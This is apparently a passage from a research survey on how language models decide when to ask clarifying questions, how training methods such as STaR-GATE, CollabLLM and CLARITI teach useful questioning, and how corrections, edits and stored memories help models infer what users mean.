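*Bayesian Preference Elicitation with Language Models* (Handa, Gal et al., 2024) combined a language model with a statistical model to learn which news articles people would like to read. GPT-4 listed ten features that might matter, such as whether an article discusses science, and ranked them by importance. The statistical model then chose the most informative pair of options to compare, and GPT-4 put the comparison into words. After the person answered, the statistical model updated its estimate of how much they cared about each feature.

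About 40 people tried each version of the system. They answered questions for five minutes, then chose between real articles in 15 pairs. The full system predicted their choices better than one in which GPT-4 also chose the comparisons. But when GPT-4 made the predictions, its own open-ended questions worked far better than comparisons from either source. Unlike a choice between two options, a free-form answer can mention something that isn't on the list of ten features.

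### When every mistake costs the same

Information gain works well in 20 Questions because the player has one thing to find out and every wrong guess is equally bad. *When to Ask, When to Answer* (Khebour and Krishnaswamy, 2026) studies a shopping task with both properties. A customer mentions an item, such as "that jacket", and the assistant has to identify it from a list of candidates. The assistant earns +1 for the right item and −1 for a wrong one. It can ask up to three questions and loses 0.1 for each.

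With two equally likely jackets, a guess is worth 0 on average, while asking a question that separates them is worth 1 − 0.1 = 0.9. With more jackets, a guess is worth even less. So asking is better than guessing whenever more than one candidate remains and a question can separate them. The best system that Khebour and Krishnaswamy trained with reinforcement learning followed this rule in over 99% of its decisions. But the same rule would have an assistant ask about the colour of a chart, so success at this game doesn't show that a model can tell which uncertainties matter.

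Without training, the small Qwen model scored 0.486 per case, lower than the 0.584 for a policy of never asking. It asked a question in 51.9% of the cases that needed none and failed to ask in 73.9% of the ambiguous ones. Most of its questions offered to put something in the cart or help in some other way. Its prompt hadn't mentioned that the task was to identify an item, so the result reflects the model's habits more than its judgement.

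### When the model can't use the answer

The value of a clarifying question also depends on how many correct answers the model can give. Tang and colleagues distinguish world ambiguity, the number of correct answers to the user's question, from model ambiguity, the number of those answers the model can give. They propose that a model should decline to answer if it can give none of them, answer if it can give one, and ask a clarifying question if it can give two or more. When they tested how well existing methods, including INTENT-SIM, detected model ambiguity, most did little better than chance.

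The rule is sensible for a model that doesn't know other readings exist, but less convincing for one that recognises a reading and doesn't know the answer to it. In the *Jungle Book* example, suppose the model knows who voiced the snake in the 1967 film, and knows there was a 2016 film but not who was in it. If the two films are equally likely, and a right answer is worth 10, a wrong one −5 and "I don't know" 0, then answering at once is worth 2.5 on average. Asking which film the user means averages 5, because the model can then either answer correctly or admit that it doesn't know. The question is therefore worth 2.5, even though the model knows only one of the answers. If the model can search the web for the other one, the question is worth 7.5. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that their measure leaves out readings a model can recognise but not answer.

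### Assistance games

All of these calculations assume that the machine is trying to maximise the user's utility. An assistance game makes that assumption explicit. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) adapts the idea from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2016) to conversation. The user and the assistant are two players with a shared reward: how well the outcome fits the user's intent, minus the burden on the user along the way. Only the user knows the intent. The assistant starts with probabilities for what it might be and updates them based on what the user says.

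In such a game, the assistant's reward depends on something only the user can tell it, so it has its own reason to ask, but only while it is unsure. An assistant that gives fiscal quarters a probability of 1 expects a reward of 10 whether it acts now or after an answer, so asking adds nothing to its expected reward, even if that interpretation is wrong.

The user can also teach the assistant by correcting it. Suppose the employee is certain to notice a wrong report, and having to send it back subtracts 3 from the value of the outcome, while answering a question subtracts 1. Acting first is then worth 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × (10 − 3) = 9.1 and asking first is worth 10 − 1 = 9, so the assistant should make its best guess. As the chance that the employee misses the mistake grows, asking first quickly becomes the better choice.

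Nguyen-Hien and colleagues built REVOIR, a system that makes this comparison before each move. On a household planning task with a simulated user, it satisfied 56–59% of the user's preferences, while a model fine-tuned for the task satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions. REVOIR also did about 6 points better than a system that always asked. On ambiguous factual questions where the simulated user could correct a wrong answer, it often found that asking first had no advantage. Ordinary reasoning models didn't adapt, and asked for clarification less often the longer they reasoned.

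### Where language models depart from the theory

Ordinary training doesn't guarantee that a language model shares the user's reward, and ratings of single replies may favour guessing over asking. REVOIR and Dong and colleagues' method avoid this problem by using a fixed rule to decide whether to ask. The rule compares estimates supplied by the model, so the quality of the decision depends on the quality of those estimates.

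The theory assumes that the probabilities are reliable and consistent with each other. Choudhury and colleagues found that models put far too much confidence in a few candidates and often suggested candidates that earlier answers had already ruled out. The results also depend on the order of the calculation. A model can start from a possible intent and predict the answer, or start from a possible answer and infer the intent. Both orders would give the same result if the probabilities were consistent, but for GPT-4o, switching from the first to the second cut the success rate with celebrities from 86% to 55%.

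The true intent also has to be among those the model considers. If the employee wanted last quarter's report as a template for a new one, the model won't discover this by calculating whether they meant the fiscal or calendar quarter. The user must be able to answer, too. Kobalczyk and colleagues assume truthful, definite answers, but note that real people can be wrong or say they don't know.

Most of these methods look only one question ahead, so they can miss questions that are useful together. Suppose the report needs a special format only if it is both for the board and for publication, and each of these has an independent probability of 0.4. The right format scores 10 and the wrong one −5. If the assistant learns only that the report is for the board, the chance that it needs the special format is 40%, so the assistant would still choose the ordinary one. Either question alone therefore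 adds 0 to the expected score, and Dong and colleagues' algorithm would ask neither. But knowing both answers would add 0.16 × 15 = 2.4. If each question deducts 1 and the assistant asks the second only after a yes to the first, the expected deduction is 1.4, which leaves a net gain of 1.

Utility is the hardest quantity to supply. REVOIR has a language model score how well each action would serve each possible intent, and lets the user set the penalty for asking a question. *From Questions to Decisions* (2026) avoids the problem by testing agents on planning decisions that a computer program can solve exactly. A person holds facts that are missing from the agent's records, and the program calculates how much worse the plan would be without each one. This gives the value of every question without anyone having to judge it, but few requests to an office assistant have an objective precise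 enough for such a calculation.

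## How are models trained to ask better questions?

A model can learn which questions are worth asking without calculating their value. Most training methods let the model ask questions, have a user simulator reply, and reward the model if the finished work suits the user. The model then becomes more likely to ask the kinds of questions that led to good work. The results depend on how the trainers define good work and whether they penalize the model for asking.

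### From ideal answers to whole conversations

An early method rewards a conversation for making an ideal answer easier to predict. Andukuri, Fränken and colleagues (2024), in *STaR-GATE*, used three language models. The oracle, GPT-4, read a description of a fictional user and an everyday request, such as which wine goes best with steak, and wrote the ideal answer for that user. The roleplayer read the same description and answered questions in character. The questioner, a small Mistral model, saw only the request. It held ten conversations with the roleplayer about each request, and each conversation s earned the reward

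log p(g | t, s),

where t is the request, g is the oracle's answer, and p is the probability that the original questioner gives to that answer. Andukuri and colleagues fine-tuned the questioner on the best of the ten conversations and then repeated the process.

After two rounds, its answers beat those of the original model on 72% of tasks. But the reward does not encourage the model to stop asking, and a version fine-tuned only on questions got worse at answering. Andukuri and colleagues therefore also trained the model on its own answers to the chosen conversations. When they used the oracle's answers instead, the model started making things up, plausibly because those answers relied on facts about the user that the questions had not revealed.

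In *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024) score clarifying questions and direct answers on the same scale. They simulate one user for each correct answer to a question. For "Who won the US Open?", a direct answer of "Coco Gauff" satisfies the user who meant the women's singles but not the one who meant the men's, so it scores 0.5. A clarifying question scores 1 if the model goes on to give both users the right name. If a question has only one meaning, asking and answering can both score 1, and the only penalty for asking is that answering wins the tie.

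These scores produce pairs of replies, one preferred and one rejected, for direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common form of preference training. For a preferred reply w and a rejected reply l, DPO pushes up

log [π(w) / π₀(w)] − log [π(l) / π₀(l)],

where π is the probability that the model now gives to a reply and π₀ is the probability it gave before this training.

Zhang and colleagues tested the method on AmbigQA with three small models. They first had the models ask a question every time, and chose the preferred questions either by their simulated outcomes or by a reward model trained on ratings of single replies. Choosing by outcomes raised the score for correct answers by 4 to 6 points out of 100. This suggests that ratings of single replies are poor at identifying useful questions, which is part of the common explanation for why models tend to answer rather than ask. It doesn't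 show that such ratings make models ask less, because every model in this comparison always asked.

Deciding when to ask was harder. A Llama 2 model that could choose between asking and answering correctly judged whether a question was ambiguous 53.7% of the time, compared with 52.1% for a random choice that asked equally often. It was somewhat better at judging when a question was clear and its own answer was correct (62% against 55%).

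Another approach is to show the model examples of when to clarify and when to answer. *Learning to Clarify* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2024) starts from conversations that show the right choice at each point. The model writes its own response there, and a response that makes the wrong choice becomes the rejected one in a DPO pair. If the choice is right, a simulator plays out the rest of the conversation, and the response becomes the preferred one only if the final answer is good enough, so a sensible question isn't preferred if the model can't use the user's reply.

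With only 50 training conversations about financial documents, this method scored 82 out of 100 for choosing between asking and answering, compared with 69 for ordinary fine-tuning on the same conversations. With 250 conversations, the scores were 90 and 87, so the method helps most when there are few examples.

Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, did without such labels and extended the idea beyond questions to suggestions and partial drafts. They simulate the next few turns after a reply, and score the resulting conversation as

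task success − cost of length + interactivity.

Task success is scored by comparing the finished work with a reference. The penalty for length rises with the amount of text, up to 1, and a language model rates interactivity from 0 to 1. The reward for a reply is the average score over simulated continuations of the conversation.

In one example, a user asks for a function that splits a text file into words. The original Llama model wrote one that also made everything lower case and removed common words, which the user hadn't wanted. A judge that scored each reply on its own rated this fuller answer above one that first checked what the user needed, but the reward based on future turns was higher for the reply that checked.

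Wu and colleagues report that task performance rose by an average of 18.5% in relative terms. The trained model's programs passed their tests 13% of the time, compared with 11% for the same Llama model instructed to ask questions, and its maths answers were correct 16.5% of the time, compared with 12.5%. Interactivity improved much more, but the training had directly rewarded a similar rating.

The results with people are stronger evidence. In one study, 201 participants each wrote a document with one of three assistants. Those who used CollabLLM were 17.6% more satisfied than those who used the original model and spent 10.4% less time. They also spent 15.6% less time than those who used the model instructed to ask questions. One participant said the instructed model asked the same questions "over and over", and a CollabLLM user complained of having to give it the same information twice.

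Wu and colleagues then tested CollabLLM on a task it hadn't been trained for, answering questions about passages of text. It asked for clarification on 53% of ambiguous questions, up from 16% for the original model, but also on 28% of clear ones, up from 10%. The gap between the two rates grew from 7 points to 25, so the model had also become better at telling ambiguous questions from clear ones. Even so, if one request in ten were ambiguous, it would ask about five needless questions for every useful one.

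### Hiding details and rewarding their recovery

Rewarding a model for task success requires a way to measure success, but few everyday requests come with a reference answer. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues, 2026) solves this by starting with the complete intent and deriving the request from it. The paper applies this method to image generation, where the intent is a full description of the picture.

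1. They take a long description of a photograph from DOCCI, a public collection of descriptions written by people.
2. A language model splits it into separate details. It gives each one an importance between 0 and 1 and a yes-or-no check, such as "Is the background a blue sky?"
3. A program hides between 1 and 15 of the details, choosing important ones more often.
4. A language model rewrites the rest as a short, natural request.

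One such request is for a picture looking up at a yellow, diamond-shaped caution sign on a dark pole, with two birds on a light pole nearby. It leaves out eight details. The most important is that the sign shows a black horse and buggy. Others are that the horse and buggy face right, the sky is blue, and the scene includes a tree.

The assistant, a model called Qwen3-8B, sees only the request. During training it asks exactly as many questions as there are hidden details, though it doesn't know the number in advance. The simulated user has the full description, with instructions to answer only what the assistant asks and to state no preference where the description is silent. The assistant then writes its own description for the image generator, and a judge model runs the check for each hidden detail. The reward is

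r = hidden details recovered ÷ hidden details.

Pranav M R and colleagues also calculated a version that weighted the details by importance. It ranked all their results in the same order.

The reward has the same basis as the value of information. Because it comes at the end of the conversation, training can credit a question for making a later question useful, which methods that look only one question ahead can't do. But the model doesn't learn whether to ask a question, only which one to ask, because the number of questions is fixed and the reward has no penalty for asking.

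### One training step

Training repeats the following cycle.

1. The program picks eight requests, and the model holds 32 separate conversations about each, 256 in total.
2. Each conversation gets its reward. Suppose that in conversation A the assistant asks what the sign shows and what is behind it, and ends up recovering six of the eight hidden details. Its reward is 0.75. In conversation B it asks about the season and the artistic style, and recovers two, for a reward of 0.25.
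3. The program subtracts the average reward for the same request. If the 32 conversations about the caution sign average 0.40, A gets 0.75 − 0.40 = +0.35 and B gets −0.15.
4. The program adjusts the weights so that everything the model wrote in A becomes slightly more likely, and everything it wrote in B slightly less. This includes its private reasoning and its final description. The size of each push is proportional to the figure from step 3.

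Subtracting the average reward stops the model from earning credit for easy guesses. For example, a blue sky is a natural assumption for an outdoor picture. If nearly all 32 descriptions mention one, it raises the average about as much as it raises each reward, so the effect cancels out. Subtracting the average also makes rewards comparable between easy and hard requests.

The credit is coarse because a pointless question in conversation A is rewarded along with the good questions around it. Over many conversations, though, the pointless question should appear about as often in bad ones, so the effects should mostly cancel out. Training took up to 300 of these steps. Including a second version of the assistant, the total was roughly 150,000 conversations, none of which involved a person.

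### What the training changed

On 78 new requests, with a simulated user who answered every question, the original model recovered 27.7% of the hidden details and the trained model recovered 78.2%. Without asking questions, they recovered 14.8% and 13.6%, so the training hadn't made the model better at guessing what pictures contain. Asking questions raised recovery by about 13 percentage points for the original model and 65 for the trained one.

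Part of the improvement came from broader questions. The original model tended to ask about single facts, such as "What color are the lanterns?", while the trained model preferred openings like "What specific elements should be included". Pranav M R and colleagues audited the simulated user's answers and found that 31% contained two or more hidden details, although the simulator was instructed to give one at a time. They conclude that the model wasn't exploiting the simulator, since it had asked about the topic of nearly every detail it received. That seems fair, but the reward does favour broad questions, because a question that takes a paragraph to answer counts the same as one that takes a word.

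Real users lose patience, so Pranav M R and colleagues trained a second version with a simulated user who could stop answering at any point. They expected it to learn to ask the most valuable questions first. But when both versions faced impatient users, the second recovered 65.9% of hidden details, while the first, trained with patient users, recovered 69.1%.

Both versions also asked too few questions when they could choose when to stop. With patient users, the first version asked on average 1.9 fewer questions than when it had to ask one per hidden detail, and the second asked 4.8 fewer. Recovery fell by 7 to 13 points across the four combinations of assistant and user. This is unsurprising, since the training never included the decision to stop.

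### The study with people

Pranav M R and colleagues then ran a preregistered study (they recorded their plan before collecting the data) with 76 people and 456 rounds. In each round, a participant looked at a photograph, wrote a request for an image that matched it, and answered up to 15 questions, stopping whenever they liked. Everyone used both the original model and the trained one, without knowing in advance what either would ask.

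| Average per round | Original model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Questions answered | 4.90 | 2.81 |
| Time | 534 seconds | 440 seconds |
| Words in questions and answers | 195 | 267 |
| Gain in similarity, image to photograph | 0.0085 | 0.0160 |
| Gain in similarity, final text to full description | 0.0177 | 0.0350 |

The gains measure how much closer the result came to the target than the participant's first request would have. They are small for both models, on a similarity score with a maximum of 1. The trained model's advantage was statistically significant, but for images it was less than 0.01 before adjusting for the photograph and the number of questions, and 0.014 after. Nobody asked the participants whether they could see the difference. On one of the other measures, which compares the text with the photograph, results got worse with both models, though less so with the trained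 one.

People answered fewer questions but read and wrote more. The trained model's questions were about 21 words longer, and people's answers about 17 words longer. Some of the time saved may have been waiting time, because the trained model produced half as much text per round, mostly because its private reasoning was shorter. Pranav M R and colleagues suggest that people stopped earlier because they felt they had said enough. They may also have tired of long questions, and the study didn't measure satisfaction or mental effort.

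The task was also unusually well suited to asking questions, because participants could answer almost any of them by looking at the photograph in front of them. Someone who wants a picture for a birthday card may not have decided whether it should include a tree. The study tested one small model, with 8 billion weights, on one kind of task and compared it only with its original version, so it can't show whether the method works better than CollabLLM or than using a stronger model.

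### Rewarding questions about software

Details of a picture matter roughly equally under the hidden-detail reward, but a programmer may need one error message more than everything else the user left out. Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) measured how much different kinds of information matter before designing their reward. They removed different kinds of information from real reports of software problems and gave the reports to a coding agent. The share it solved fell from 43.8% to 23.7%. Information about the error appeared to matter most, followed by details of how to implement the fix, but the estimates were too uncertain to establish the order.

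Vijayvargiya and colleagues trained CLARITI, another model based on Qwen3-8B, using the average of four scores for a set of questions as the reward. The obvious alternative was to reward the model when the agent solved the problem after hearing the answers, but they judged that running the agent for up to 30 steps to score each set of questions would take too much compute.

- Non-redundancy is the share of questions that the report doesn't already answer.
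- Diversity is the share that don't resemble other questions, including questions about other reports.
- Answerability is the share whose answers appear in the original, complete report.
- Relevance is the average importance of the kinds of information the questions seek.

The scores apply in that order, and a set of questions that does badly enough on one gets zero and is not scored on the rest. Without this order, the model could read in a report that a program failed with exit code 1, ask for the exit code, and score well on answerability without learning anything.

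In a test on 250 incomplete reports, the model asked all its questions before the agent began work, and a simulated user answered them from the complete version of each report.

| Source of the questions | Problems solved | Questions per report | Share answerable |
|---|---|---|---|
| No questions | 22.4% | 0 | – |
| GPT-5 nano | 29.6% | 5.2 | 34% |
| GPT-5 | 35.6% | 5.1 | 37% |
| CLARITI after fine-tuning on examples only | 24.2% | 1.5 | 38% |
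| CLARITI without the answerability score | 24.4% | 2.5 | 34% |
| CLARITI without the relevance score | 32.0% | 2.2 | 39% |
| CLARITI | 36.8% | 3.0 | 37% |
| None needed (complete report) | 41.6% | 0 | – |

CLARITI solved only three more of the 250 problems than GPT-5, effectively a tie, but it asked 41% fewer questions. Only about one of its three questions per report had an answer in the complete version, compared with about two of GPT-5's five. CLARITI seems to have gained more from each answer by choosing better subjects, since 26% of its questions were about the error, compared with 10% of GPT-5's. For a report about unwanted spaces in a PDF, CLARITI first asked for screenshots of the correct and incorrect output. One of GPT-5's questions was how an intermediate file represented the spaces, which few users would know.

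Removing the answerability score eliminated nearly all the benefit. Vijayvargiya and colleagues attribute this to unanswerable questions cluttering the agent's instructions. But that can't fully explain the loss, because GPT-5 nano asked more questions, with the same share answerable, and still helped the agent considerably.

They also argue that the information people omit most often isn't what agents need most, which would make the relevance score essential. But their figures conflict. In the text, 65% of the incomplete reports they studied lacked a description of the expected behaviour, while the table gives that figure for error information. If the table is right, people most often omit error information, which is also what agents need most.

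### When asking spreads too far

Training a model to ask questions can also make it ask unnecessary ones. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes this happening during the development of Beam, a large open-weight model. One of the two models that Beam later learned from was trained on tasks such as customer service. The simulated users in these tasks didn't always give all the necessary information at the start, so the model sometimes had to ask follow-up questions. After this training, it began asking needless questions in other conversations.

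Reflection doesn't explain the spread in detail, but elsewhere in the report it gives a formula for how habits grow during reinforcement learning. If a share π of the model's replies show a habit, and those replies earn g more reward than the alternatives (in standard deviations), then

rate of change of log [π / (1 − π)] ∝ g × π × (1 − π).

A habit found in half of replies grows about 25 times as fast on this scale as one found in 1%, given the same advantage in reward. Reflection tested the formula on other habits, such as unnecessary formatting, but not on follow-up questions. If it applies to them, reinforcement learning would be slow to increase asking in a model that almost never asks. That would be a good reason to fine-tune the model on examples of questions first, as Vijayvargiya and colleagues did. It would also mean that once asking is common, even a small reward for it in ordinary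 conversation could spread it quickly.

To reverse the spread, Reflection changed the reward for ordinary conversations. A judge model already compared each reply with a fixed reply from another model, and Reflection added two graders. One penalised unnecessary content, including follow-up questions, and the other penalised withheld content, including clarifying instead of answering. The penalty for each fault depended on how often people agreed when a grader reported it, so a less reliable grader had less influence. Reflection then multiplied the reward by both graders' factors, so a reply the judge liked could still score poorly if it ended with a needless question.

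Reflection says that this reduced follow-up questions and clarifications, but gives no figures. It also doesn't report how often the model still asked when a request was truly unclear. That omission matters because the reward judged only the reply to the user's first message, without simulating the rest of the conversation. Zhang and colleagues had set out to fix this same weakness.

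## How do corrections, edits and examples show what the user meant?

People often notice what they left out of a request only when they see the result. For example, an employee might receive a report covering July to September and realize they didn't say that their company's quarters differ from calendar quarters. They can tell the model this, edit the figures, or attach last quarter's report as an example. This feedback reaches the model through its prompt and doesn't change its weights.

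### What happens after a misunderstanding

*Human–AI Collaboration at Scale* (Shao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) analysed 249,834 Claude.ai conversations from April and May 2026 and found friction, meaning anything that slowed the user's progress towards their goal, in 49.7% of them. The user alone caused 19.4% of the friction, nearly always by leaving something out, and the model alone caused 38.6%. Both contributed to the other 42.0%, typically because the user left something out and the model guessed wrong.

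In 78.7% of the conversations with friction, users tried to recover, for example by correcting the model or supplying missing material. The outcome was productive in 81.5% of cases when they challenged the model's reasoning, 80.3% when they asked for a simpler output, and 76.8% when they corrected a factual error. Users who only reworded their request tended to do worse.

These figures don't show that challenging the reasoning works better than rewording. Users who can find a flaw in an argument may know more about the subject, and some who reword have a problem that no wording would fix, such as an image the model can't open. The definition of "productive" also includes friction that leads to clarification, which favours any response that seeks it.

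A language model labelled the friction and its outcomes. Shao and colleagues checked each type of label on ten public conversations. The model's labels matched theirs 56% of the time at first, and they rewrote its instructions until the labels matched on all ten. Because they tuned the instructions on those same conversations, the perfect match is weak evidence that the labels are accurate on others.

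*User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026) measured the value of feedback more directly, by having models revise the same replies with and without it. On 1,000 examples from real conversations, Gemini 3 Flash, a large model, resolved the user's issue in 70% of cases without the feedback and 89% with it. Qwen3-8B, a small model, went from 26% to 53%.

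Another model judged whether each revision had addressed the feedback, a measure that favours revisions by a model that has read the feedback. The judging model also agreed poorly with a human annotator, with a kappa of 0.24 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). The exact percentages are therefore uncertain.

Don-Yehiya and colleagues also left out about half of the feedback they found, because it reflected one person's wishes. Their example is a user who asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan. The omitted feedback may be more useful than the rest for inferring intent. A model can sometimes find a factual error by rereading its answer, but it can't learn that way that the user wants a vegan recipe.

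A cleaner test used good answers that had been damaged on purpose. For example, one database command was changed to delete every account instead of only inactive ones. The judge's decisions closely matched people's (kappa = 0.81), and even vague feedback helped.

| Feedback on the damaged answer | Fixed by the large model | Fixed by the small model |
|---|---|---|
| None, only a request to improve it | 86.3% | 49.2% |
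| Something is wrong | 89.7% | 59.5% |
| What is wrong | 92.8% | 65.9% |
| How to fix it | 95.6% | 80.8% |

Don-Yehiya and colleagues then had a judge choose between the two revisions without seeing the feedback. In the real conversations where only the revision written with feedback had resolved the issue, the judge chose that revision 34% of the time for the large model and 54% for the small one. The researchers attribute these low rates to a bias towards changes of style, and to judges missing the same errors that models miss when they revise. A simpler explanation may be that in some cases the user said what they wanted only in the correction, so a judge shown only the original request couldn't tell which revision was better.

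### Correcting the model's interpretation

A correction is more useful if the user doesn't have to repeat it. *MemPrompt* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2022) described an early system for reusing corrections with GPT-3.

1. A user asks, "What word is similar to good?" GPT-3 replies that the homophone of "good" is "wood". The reply contains an answer and also a statement of how GPT-3 understood the task, which was to find a word that sounds similar.
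2. The user criticises the stated understanding, explaining that "similar to" means "with similar meaning".
3. The system stores the question together with the criticism.
4. Later, the user asks for a word similar to "surprised". The system searches its memory for the closest earlier question and, if the match is close enough, adds the stored criticism to the new question.
5. GPT-3 reads both and replies that the synonym of "surprised" is "amazed".

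Users can judge a model's stated understanding of their question without knowing the right answer, because they know what they meant to ask. In one test, the user wants to recover a word from the letters "elylarg". GPT-3 treats it as an anagram, but the letters have only been rotated. The user can point this out without working out that the word is "largely". Similarly, an employee who doesn't know what the company earned last quarter can still see that a report headed "July to September" covers the wrong months.

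This works only if the stated understanding matches what the model did. In the word tasks, when GPT-3 described the task correctly, its answer was almost always right. In a harder task, GPT-3 had to judge whether behaviour was acceptable and say which moral issue it involved. There, the correlation between a correct understanding and a correct judgement was only 0.36.

The experiments also didn't test whether people can spot a misunderstanding themselves. The simulated users gave feedback when GPT-3's answer was wrong, but a real user might not know it was wrong.

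| Task | No memory | Recent feedback in every prompt | MemPrompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synonyms, homophones and similar | 37% | 80% | 98% |
| Unscrambling words | 77% | 91% | 90% |
| Moral judgement, feedback names a category | 48% | not tested | 60% |
| Moral judgement, feedback in free text | 34% | not tested | 45% |

For the word tasks, the figures show how often GPT-3 understood the request. The middle column shows results for a simpler method that filled every prompt with as much recent feedback as would fit. Its prompts cost about three times as much, but it did just as well at unscrambling words, so careful retrieval isn't always necessary when the memory is small.

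### When the system retrieves the wrong memory

MemPrompt assumes that similar requests go wrong in similar ways, but requests can look alike and need different treatment. Suppose the employee has corrected the assistant by telling it to use fiscal quarters, and later asks for the quarterly sales of a competitor that reports by calendar quarter. The stored correction would then cause the assistant to use the wrong quarters.

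In one of Madaan and colleagues' examples, someone looks up an ex-girlfriend on Instagram and is pleased to find her less pretty than before. The system retrieved feedback about looking at people's social media, and GPT-3 judged the behaviour good. The reference answer was "bad", because the issue was judging people by their looks.

Madaan and colleagues examined a sample of the moral cases in which GPT-3's understanding didn't match the reference. About 30% of the mismatches were only differences in wording. An irrelevant memory caused another 18%. In 50%, GPT-3 focused on an unimportant detail, and bad retrieval caused 30% of those cases. Retrieval therefore contributed to about a third of the mismatches.

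The opposite error is to miss useful stored feedback because it came from a situation that looks different. Descriptions of filling in a false time sheet and of telling your parents you are studying while at a party share few words, but both situations involve lying to someone in authority. Madaan and colleagues trained a model to predict what feedback a new situation would need, then searched for stored feedback that resembled the prediction. This raised the score for free-text feedback from 38.5% to 45.2%.

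### Inferring a preference from an edit

Many users fix a draft without explaining what was wrong with it. In *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits*, Gao, Taymanov and colleagues (2024) built a system called CIPHER that turns these edits into a written preference. The version that retrieves five past preferences handles each document as follows:

1. It finds the five earlier documents most similar to the new one and retrieves the preference it noted for each.
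2. GPT-4 merges these into one description, such as "bullet points, brief".
3. GPT-4 writes the summary or email to fit that description.
4. The user edits the result.
5. If the user changed little, CIPHER stores the description it has just used. If not, it asks GPT-4 which preference would best explain the edits and stores the answer.

When the user changes little in a draft, CIPHER doesn't prompt GPT-4 to explain the edits. GPT-4 would wrongly infer that the user has no preferences, when the draft already satisfied the ones they have.

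The aim is to minimise the total amount of editing,

Σ Δ(y, y′), summed over all documents,

where y is the draft, y′ is the user's version, and Δ is the smallest number of tokens (words or pieces of words) that one would have to insert, delete or replace to turn one into the other.

GPT-4 also simulated the user, with a different hidden preference for each kind of document. For Wikipedia pages, for example, the preference was bullet points, and for news articles it was playful stories for young children. CIPHER had to infer from the text which preference applied. The table gives the average number of tokens edited per document, over 200 documents, for the best version of each method.

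| Method | Summaries | Emails |
|---|---|---|
| No learning | 241 | 156 |
| One preference inferred from all past edits | 290 | 134 |
| Similar past edits as examples | 193 | 155 |
| CIPHER | 165 | 42 |
| True preference supplied | 33 | 9 |

CIPHER reduced editing by about 31% for summaries and 73% for emails. Using one preference for everything made summaries worse than not learning, because a style that suits Wikipedia pages doesn't suit a children's story. CIPHER still required far more editing than a system given the true preference, mostly because GPT-4 inferred the wrong preferences from the edits. For example, it sometimes missed that the user wanted the text to address the reader as "you".

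Gao and colleagues also ran a small test in which three participants edited 20 texts to fit a preference the researchers had given them. CIPHER wrote some of the texts, and a system that knew the preference wrote the others. The participants changed 211 tokens in CIPHER's texts and 98 in the others. Because the preference was assigned, the test doesn't show how well CIPHER would learn a person's own taste.

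An edit is harder to interpret than a correction because it doesn't come with a reason. If the employee replaces July's figures with October's, they may always want fiscal quarters, want them only in this report, or just want the latest month. An edit can also be incomplete. *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (2026), which uses edits to change a model's weights, points out that the edited version is better than the original but may still be far from what the user wants.

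A system can correct some of its misreadings from how users respond to its inferences. *Promptile* (2026) suggests stored fragments of a user's past prompts for reuse. If the user keeps rewriting a fragment, it stores the new version. If they often reject a fragment in a certain situation, it suggests that fragment less in similar situations. The preferences CIPHER infers are plain text, so a user could also read and fix them directly.

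### Showing an example

MemPrompt depends on few-shot prompting, which means putting examples of a task in the prompt. Its prompts contain a few sample questions with clarifications and answers. These examples show GPT-3 how to state its understanding and how to use a stored criticism.

Users can also show what they want by attaching a piece of work they like. An employee who needs a quarterly report can attach last quarter's, which shows which months the quarters cover, the usual length, the order of the sections and the colour of the charts, including details the employee would never think to mention. But the model has to work out which features to copy. If the old report has a page about a store closure, the new one probably shouldn't. An instruction to use fiscal quarters makes the dates clear, but it doesn't cover the other features.

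Past edits are also examples, since each shows a draft and the version the user wanted. When Gao and colleagues put five similar edits directly into the prompt, editing fell by 20% for summaries but hardly at all for emails. Converting the edits into written preferences before adding them to the prompt worked better on both tasks, and used about a third as many tokens for summaries and a fifth as many for emails. GPT-4 was apparently better at following a stated preference than at inferring one from examples while writing.

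Examples and corrections can also work together. In the moral-judgement tasks, Madaan and colleagues chose sample questions for each prompt that were similar to the new question. Adding stored feedback to these prompts improved results by a further 10%.

### Memory in current assistants

Storing preferences and adding them to later prompts is now common, according to *BenchPreS* (2026), which cites OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. ChatGPT's saved memories resemble MemPrompt's stored criticisms. According to OpenAI, ChatGPT originally saved memories only during a conversation, usually after a strong cue such as an instruction to remember something. Since April 2025 it has also drawn on past chats, using a background process that picks out useful information. This is closer to CIPHER, because the user doesn't have to state the preference as a rule. OpenAI's figures for how well ChatGPT follows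 preferences rose from 55.3% in 2025 to 71.3% in 2026, according to Windows Report's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization*.

*Decision Context* (2026) gives three reasons why corrections are harder to store than facts about the user. Users may correct the same behaviour several times, and only the latest version counts. Corrections often carry conditions, such as "for enterprise clients". It is often unclear how widely a correction applies.

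Lessons from past feedback are also hard to retrieve. In *Why Bother Me Again?*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents remember how users like to be helped, including when to ask before acting. Four simulated users, based on characters from *The Office* and *The Big Bang Theory*, reacted to the agent over 99 sessions. Agents with no memory then chose the user's preferred behaviour 49.6% of the time, only slightly better than the 45.2% expected by chance. Three systems that searched a store of memories did no better, at about 50%. A system that kept its notes in one file, which the agent read in full, reached 59.2%.

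In one case, a user had objected to a reminder sent by an agent. When the agent later had to decide whether to send another, one of the search systems found the original reminder but not the objection, although it had stored both. Searching by similarity tends to find memories about the same subject, and an objection to how the agent behaved may barely mention the subject. In a sample of such decisions, the search systems supplied a relevant preference in 7 of 334 cases, while the file did so in 60 of 111.

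When users wanted one thing at work and another at home, agents that read the file got both right in only 14.4% of cases, compared with 21.8% for agents with no memory. In a personal session, one user had asked for one task at a time. The system recorded this as a general rule, and most agents then applied it at work, where the user wanted something else.

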